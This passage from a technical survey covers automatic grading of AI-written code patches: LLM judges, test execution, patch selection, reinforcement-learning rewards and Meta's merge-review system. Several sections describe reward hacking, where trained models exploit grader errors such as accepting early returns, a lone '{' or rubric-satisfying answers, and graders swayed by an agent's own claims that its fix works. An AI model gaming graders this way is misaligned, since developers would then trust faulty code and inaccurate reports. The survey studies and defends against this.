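Another approach is to ask the model several different questions about the same code. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, present SWE-Judge, which has five strategies:

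1. Score the code directly.
2. Score it, then check the reasons given and adjust the score.
3. Decide whether it is equivalent to a reference solution.
4. Write tests and assess the code against them.
5. Analyse the reference solution first, then assess the code.

SWE-Judge tries different combinations of strategies on a few samples from each dataset, keeps the best combination and merges its scores. Its scores correlated 5.9% to 183.8% better with human ratings or test results than those of earlier automatic measures. For code generation and program repair, it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. A correlation can be high even if a judge is too lenient with every patch, so these results don't show how many wrong patches SWE-Judge would accept.

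The model doesn't run the tests it writes, and the five prompts about the diff can't reveal information missing from all of them, such as whether a file imports a package when the diff doesn't show it.

Repeated votes have the same limit. Suppose a grader is wrong on 20% of patches. If nine votes erred independently, the majority would be wrong on only 2% of patches. But if half of the errors came from a cause that affects every vote, such as a missing declaration, all nine votes would be wrong together on 10% of patches, and adding more votes would not lower the majority's error rate below that.

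Different models also make some of the same errors. In Li's study of agent versions, averaging three models' verdicts added little to an audit. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a reviewer of AI-written patches by using another model, taking more votes and supplying different evidence. Only supplying different evidence helped consistently.

### Running the code

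The evidence that helped was the result of running the tests. Guo and colleagues deliberately used weaker models to review patches by GPT-5.4. In one set-up, the reviewer received organized notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions, but nobody had checked the notes. In the other, it also learned whether the patch had passed the official tests. On 122 patches, the reviewers rejected these shares of wrong and correct ones:

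| Reviewer | Unchecked notes: wrong / correct | With test results: wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% / 66% | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% / 41% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

With unchecked notes, the reviewers rejected correct patches almost as often as wrong ones. Given the test results, most reviewers made almost no errors, but those results were also the reference labels, so the reviewers only had to read the answer. Even then, Qwen2.5 72B rejected almost half of the correct patches. In some other cases, a small model claimed the tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. A program that acts directly on the test result avoids this mistake.

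In one of the wrong patches, GPT-5.4 was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain database query. It added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`, which looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the query still accepted 1. Running the query with 1 would have exposed the fault at once.

A grader usually has no official tests for a new bug, but it can write its own inputs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built a judge of contest programs that can run code in an isolated environment. If it rejects a program, it must normally supply an input on which the program fails, and a separate system checks that the input is legal and breaks the program. The same 35-billion-parameter model had these results:

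| Version of the judge | Correct verdicts, easy / hard problems | Faulty programs broken, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the program | 66% / 65% | 32% / 22% |
| Can also run code | 86% / 65% | 79% / 46% |
| Can run code, after training | 94% / 85% | 97% / 79% |

Two thirds of the programs were faulty, so always answering "wrong" would give about 67% accuracy. The judge did no better by reading the code. On hard problems, being able to run code didn't improve its verdicts until the researchers trained it to look for failing inputs. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, it nearly stopped running code, because most of the training programs were faulty and it could do well by guessing.

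Running code helps less when the whole program is short and the model is strong. Claude Opus 4.8 gave correct verdicts on 95% of easy and 82% of hard problems by reading alone, about the same as the trained judge. Patches depend more on code that the grader can't see, so running code may help more with them.

A failing input is also better evidence than a passing one. If a legal input breaks the program, the program is wrong, whatever the judge's explanation. When the judge finds no such input, the program may still be wrong, because the judge may not have searched well enough.

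Generated tests for real projects are less dependable, because the test itself can be wrong. Guo and colleagues kept a generated test only if it failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing. Patches that still failed the test were wrong 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time. About 30% of all non-empty patches were correct, so a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. These figures are rough because they come from only about 20 patches.

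The tests were part of a sequence of checks that rejected patches that were empty or caused errors, ran a generated test where possible, and left the remaining patches to Llama 3.1 8B. On 121 patches, the sequence rejected 76% of the wrong ones and 66% of the correct ones. The automatic checks settled only 36 patches. Llama judged the other 85 and made 19 of the 21 rejections of correct patches. Putting reliable checks first therefore helps little if they settle few cases and a weak model decides the rest.

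### Combining reading and running

Graders that read patches and graders that run tests make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a coding agent that made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

The test-based grader used the project's existing tests and sets of ten new tests that an agent wrote for the issue. It often couldn't choose between patches. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests failed correct patches and passed wrong ones.

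Their reading grader gave each patch a score between 0 and 1, which avoided ties. It read the full record of the agent's work and relied on it heavily. When the researchers trained a version on patches alone, it chose a correct patch for 37.6% of problems, down from 42.8%. In one wrong attempt, the grader gave the most attention to the agent's own remarks that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked.

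The hybrid grader works in stages. It keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores, then removes those that do worse on the project's existing tests. It ranks the rest by the sum of two numbers:

$$\text{hybrid score} = \text{generated tests passed} + \text{reading score}$$

A patch that passes 8 tests and has a reading score of 0.6 gets 8.6, which beats the 7.9 of a patch that passes 7 tests and has a reading score of 0.9. Since the reading score never exceeds 1, it only breaks ties among the patches that remain.

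| Method of choosing among 26 patches | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Generated and existing tests | 43.7% |
| Reading | 42.8% |
| Reading, then existing tests only | 47.4% |
| Hybrid | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Existing tests provided more than half of the hybrid's gain over reading, and they take less work because nobody has to write them. Filtering patches by reading score first also helped. Without that step, the result was 49.8%, probably because bad tests could then promote patches that the reading grader would have removed.

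*LatentSift* (2026) later made this approach more efficient by replacing the model that first narrows down the patches. With three coding agents and 16 patches per problem, this reduced the text processed for verification by 49% to 62% while solving at least as many problems. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that a simple combination of rubric scores and generated tests chose patches better than either alone.

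### The order of checks

These results support running the checks that give definite answers first, and leaving the model only what they can't settle:

1. **Apply the patch.** Reject an empty patch. If the patch clashes with the evaluators' own changes to a test file, record an error in the evaluation instead.
2. **Compile it.** Build the original code as well, so that the patch isn't blamed for an existing error. In the kernel benchmark, a patch that didn't compile was rejected in about 2 minutes, while building and testing one that did took about 20 minutes. The average cost was 28 cents, about as much as writing a rubric.
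3. **Run the tests.** Start with the project's own tests and any test that reproduces the bug. Use a generated test only if it fails on the original code, and if the patch fails it too, check that the issue really requires what it tests.
4. **Ask the model about the rest.** Give it the results as established facts, so that it doesn't look for compile errors in code that has already compiled. Let it answer that it is uncertain.
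5. **Score scope separately.** List unrelated edits without counting them against the fix, unless one of them breaks something.

The fourth step still matters because many wrong patches pass even large test suites. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, gave AI agents tools to build LLVM, reproduce its bugs and run its tests. Each bug came with hundreds of tests for the affected component. GPT-5's patches passed the tests for 52% of recent bugs. LLVM developers then reviewed the passing patches and found that every model had validly fixed fewer than 21% of the bugs, so at least six in ten of GPT-5's passing patches were invalid.

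However, letting the model reject patches at this stage has a cost. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patches are correct and that compiling and testing remove 400 of the 500 wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. A grader with a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 20% then reads the remaining 600:

| Method | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
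| Grader alone | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| Compiler and tests | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Compiler and tests, then grader | 400 | 40 | 91% |

The grader raises precision, but it discards 100 correct patches to remove 60 wrong ones. In practice it might do worse, because the wrong patches that pass the tests are probably harder to recognize. If a person can review the patches the grader flags, it is better to let that person decide than to reject them automatically.

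### When nothing can be built

When a project's environment can't be reconstructed, a program can still apply the patch, check its syntax and search the source for the names the patch uses. These checks would catch an invented function such as `hashtable_size`, but not every type error or mismatch with an installed library.

If the developers' fix is available, a grader can use it to decide what to look up. In *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a trained model writes two to four questions from the issue and the fix, such as which code the change should affect and what else it might break. Separate agents search the project for the answers, and the model then scores the patch. This takes about three minutes per patch.

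On a balanced set of patches for SWE-bench Verified, the trained model reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4, the best of four general models. Much of the advantage came from training, since the model reached 0.78 without asking any questions. On a second set covering several programming languages, its AUC was only 0.72.

Graders sometimes wrongly reject a correct patch because they are given a reference patch, and looking things up can prevent this. One correct patch for Matplotlib fixed the colour of an axis label with a condition inside an existing line, while the developers added a new variable. An earlier trained grader gave the patch 0.035 out of 1. Zeng and colleagues' model confirmed that the patch covered both axes and kept the existing colour settings, and gave it 0.996.

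Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict the test results. When it chose among eight patches per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% when the reading grader from R2E-Gym chose. But their model uses the developers' fix and tests to make its predictions, and a team fixing a new bug doesn't have those.

For a new bug in a project that can't be built, the most useful remaining aid is a rubric written by an agent that has read the code. Such rubrics haven't been tested in that situation, because Raghavendra and colleagues' agent worked in environments where the projects were already installed. The grader would still have to guess whether the patch compiles and how outside libraries behave, so if it accepts the patch, that verdict should be recorded as a prediction that needs a build and a test run.

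## Using a grader to pick patches, train models and approve merges

Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 250 are correct. A grader that accepts 40% of wrong patches and rejects 20% of correct ones would accept 300 of the 750 wrong patches and 200 of the 250 correct ones, so only 40% of the accepted patches would be correct. If each accepted patch earned one point of reward in training, 60% of the reward would go to wrong patches.

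Now suppose half the wrong patches don't compile, and a compiler removes them first. If the grader errs as often on the rest as it did before, it accepts 150 wrong patches instead of 300, and 57% of the accepted patches are correct (200 of 350). The gain would be larger the more of the non-compiling patches the grader would have accepted.

How much harm the wrong acceptances do depends on what happens to an accepted patch.

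### Picking one patch from several

An agent can attempt the same issue several times and submit one of the patches that the grader accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for how often this works. Let *a* be the chance that a patch is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system picks at random among the accepted patches, and submits nothing when there are none, its chance of submitting a correct patch after *N* attempts is:

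$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the grader's precision, and the second is the chance that it accepts at least one patch. In the example, *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.5. More attempts raise only the second factor, so the success rate can't exceed 40%. The table also shows a stricter grader, with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 40%:

| Attempts per issue | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Limit |
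|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one patch is correct | 25% | 44% | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| Original grader submits a correct patch | 20% | 30% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Stricter grader submits a correct patch | 15% | 26% | 38% | 47% | 50% |
| Compile check, then original grader | 20% | 33% | 47% | 55% | 57% |

With one attempt, the grader lowers the success rate from 25% to 20%, because it discards correct patches and there are no others to submit instead. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, using scores from the reading grader in R2E-Gym. When only patches that scored at least 0.5 were submitted, the share of issues solved in one attempt fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts and a stricter filter for four or more.

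The two graders in the table have the same Youden index, 0.4, but the stricter one is worse with one attempt and better with eight. False rejections matter less as attempts increase, because another correct patch can replace a rejected one. With many attempts, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

The table assumes that all issues are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent's patches are correct 45% of the time on half of the issues and 5% on the other half, and that it keeps trying until the original grader accepts one. Patches accepted on the first attempt are correct 40% of the time, but those accepted on the fourth are correct only 28% of the time, because most of the remaining issues are hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in mathematics, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports it in short programs.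 The second paper also shows that if a wrong submission does enough harm, it is best to make no attempts. In the original example, six in ten submissions are wrong, so if each wrong one does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should submit nothing, however many attempts it can make.

Many systems generate several candidate patches and submit the one with the highest score. A patch can score highest because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and each extra candidate is another chance for a badly overrated patch to be selected. As the number of candidates increases, the success rate approaches the share of correct patches among those with the very highest scores, which can be above or below the grader's average precision. In *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), success generally rose with the number of candidates when graders were trained on more than 20,000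 examples, but sometimes fell when they were trained on fewer than 5,000.

A grader can choose worse than chance. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained graders that read the full record of an agent's work. They tested these graders on 148 issues where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Picking an attempt at random found a successful one 57.9% of the time. A grader trained only on benchmark tasks did so 45.6% of the time, and the best grader, also trained on real users' sessions, did so 73.8% of the time.

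Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the best grader chose among four attempts by a single model, it beat chance by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Much of its 15.9-point gain on the mixed set may therefore come from recognizing which model made each attempt. Another grader beat chance by 7 points on Sonnet's attempts but did 8.1 points worse than chance on Opus's.

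A team that uses a grader to pick patches should compare how often its pick is correct with how often a random candidate for the same issue is correct. Accuracy across a whole benchmark can mislead, because a grader can score well by recognizing easy issues. In Iyengar's data, the grader's AUC was 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within an issue. To measure the gain from selection, the team can draw issues at random and have people or trusted tests judge every candidate patch. Checking only the grader's picks would not show whether random choices would have done as well. The team should repeat the check when the agent changes.

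### Why training seeks out wrong acceptances

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how random errors in the rewards affect this training.

The method subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the grader accepts half of all patches, so both are 0.5. A correct patch earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.4:

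$$\frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.5} = +0.6 \qquad \frac{0.4 - 0.5}{0.5} = -0.2$$

Wrong patches therefore become rarer, even though they receive 60% of the reward. The gap between the two results, 0.8, is the Youden index divided by the standard deviation. When the index is above 0, random errors mainly slow training down. At 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed that the effect reverses at 0 by training a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards.

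A real grader's errors aren't random, however. Suppose it accepts all 300 wrong patches that stop a crash by returning early from the function, and rejects the other 450 wrong ones. Its error rates are the same as before, but an early return now always gets a reward of 1, while a correct fix still averages 0.8. Training therefore favours the early return more strongly than the correct fix (+1.0 compared with +0.6). If early returns eventually replaced all the other wrong patches, the false acceptance rate would be 100% and the Youden index −0.2. The index can therefore be acceptable at the start of training and become unacceptable later.

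A model can exploit a grader's error only if it sometimes makes the mistake that the grader accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics after seeding it with worthless answers that AI judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{". They multiplied how often the model gave each answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the answer with the highest product. The answer that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. This suggests testing a patch grader, before training begins, on the mistakes that the agent already makes often.

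A model trained on a flawed reward doesn't always learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used weak test suites as the reward. About 9% of attempts earned a reward only because of gaps in the tests, but this share didn't grow during training. Close to half of those attempts contained real bugs. A grader that reads text may be easier to exploit than weak tests, since comments alone can change its verdict.

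A rubric doesn't remove the problem, even if the grader applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed requirements at the expense of qualities that the rubric left out.

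### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Shum and colleagues compared two graders that read both the agent's record and its patch. Using them to pick patches raised the share of issues solved by similar amounts, 4.7 percentage points for the first and 4.5 for the second. As training rewards, the first produced steady improvement, but the second made training unstable and eventually caused it to collapse.

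Selection depends only on which patch comes first, but training uses every score. Suppose two graders score the same four patches, with each score's distance from the average in brackets:

| Patch | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 (+0.40) | 0.9 (+0.25) |
| Correct | 0.8 (+0.30) | 0.2 (−0.45) |
| Wrong | 0.2 (−0.30) | 0.8 (+0.15) |
| Wrong | 0.1 (−0.40) | 0.7 (+0.05) |

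Both graders pick a correct patch. In training, however, the second grader encourages both wrong patches and discourages one of the correct ones.

Shum and colleagues also recommend checking how well the scores rank all the attempts and how well calibrated they are. Ranking, measured by AUC, differed by 0.095 between their two graders. If a grader is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts it scores around 0.7 are correct. The grader that worked well for training was about three times better calibrated than the other.

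The weaker grader was worse at both ranking and calibration, so the comparison can't show which one caused the collapse. Poor ranking seems more likely. A grader that scored every patch 0.2 too high would be badly calibrated, but the extra 0.2 would cancel out when training compares patches for the same issue.

The researchers then trained a better grader, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts and combined it with tests. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus the grader's score, and a finished attempt that failed earned only the score. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the grader could rank attempts within each group but couldn't put a failing attempt above a passing one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same safeguard.

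The combined reward produced a model that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the model improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward. On other benchmarks, the choice of grader mattered more than the choice between a grader and tests:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
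|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

These results may not carry over to graders that see only a diff, because SWE-RM also reads the agent's actions and command output, which can include test results.

Rewards that don't rely on tests have also worked on self-contained programming problems. In *CodeScaler* (2026), models trained with a learned grader scored 0.6 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained with tests. A weaker use of a grader is to choose examples for a model to imitate. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the share of issues solved rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, only 6 more issues out of 500. Choosing examples in which users had kept all the agent's code raised the share to 50.4%.

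In training, the most harmful error is a false acceptance that the model can learn to repeat. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a check every 20 training steps, in which a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A constant difference between their scores may reflect a fixed bias, but if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

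For patches, tests that aren't part of the reward would be a better check than a second model, because two models can miss the same mistakes. People should also read a random sample of patches, along with some of the highest scored, and look for recurring mistakes. These patches should come from the current model, because a sample from before training can't reveal an exploit the model learned later.

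### Approving merges

If a grader approves a faulty patch for merging, the patch enters the product, possibly without anyone having read it. Rejecting a correct patch usually just means that a person has to review it. False acceptance is therefore the more serious error, and the most important measure is the share of approved changes that turn out to be faulty.

That share depends heavily on which changes the grader receives. If 980 of 1,000 routine changes are good, the grader from the example approves 784 good ones and 8 bad ones, so 99% of approved changes are good, compared with 98% if every change were approved.

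This makes the best available production evidence hard to interpret. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's RADAR system, which had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, and developers reversed them at a third of the rate.

AI review is only one part of RADAR. A change written by an AI tool normally goes through these steps:

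1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and tools that Meta hasn't approved.
2. A separate model predicts the risk of an incident. By default, only the safest 20% of changes continue, or the safest 50% for tools with a good record.
3. A language model reads the diff. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
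4. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta's main AI tool for bulk changes works from preset prompts. Each prompt must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, with few of its changes rejected by people or reverted. Some purely mechanical changes skip the AI reviewer.

Low-risk changes would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model's performance by saying that flagging the riskiest 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, before any review. The published rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge.

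The paper reports that loosening the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% didn't reduce safety, but it doesn't give separate incident rates for the two limits. It also doesn't report how many faulty changes the AI reviewer approved or how many good ones it refused. The results show that a company can merge many low-risk changes this way with few recorded incidents. Meta could isolate the AI reviewer's contribution by randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes.

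Counting reverted changes also misses many faults. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that developers reverted AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. But reviewers had raised 1.92 times as many merge-blocking objections to the AI-written changes, and the AI-written code's use of computing power grew over time relative to that of human-written code. Without those reviewers, the revert rate might have been higher.

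A grader's benchmark results may be a poor guide to how well it predicts merges. When Wang and colleagues trained a grader only on benchmark tasks, it predicted which real pull requests people merged no better than chance (AUC 0.48). Training on real outcomes raised the AUC to 0.64. Merging also depends on things a grader can't see, such as a reviewer's availability or later edits by other people.

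A team therefore needs people to review a random sample of approved changes without seeing the grader's verdict, ideally before the changes are merged. Even if they find no faults in 300 changes, the true fault rate could be about 1%, or about 3,300 faulty merges at RADAR's scale. Measuring false alarms takes less extra work, because people already review the changes the grader refuses and can record which refusals were mistaken.

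The grader's comments can help a team choose which approvals a person should check. When Shen and colleagues had Claude 5.5 models review plausible but wrong patches, the models named a specific concern about the code's behaviour but passed the patch anyway in 163 reviews, and passed it without raising any concern in 106. A team could send every approval with a specific concern to a person. This would also delay some good changes, since most of the models' false alarms were about behaviour that was also present in the developers' own fix.
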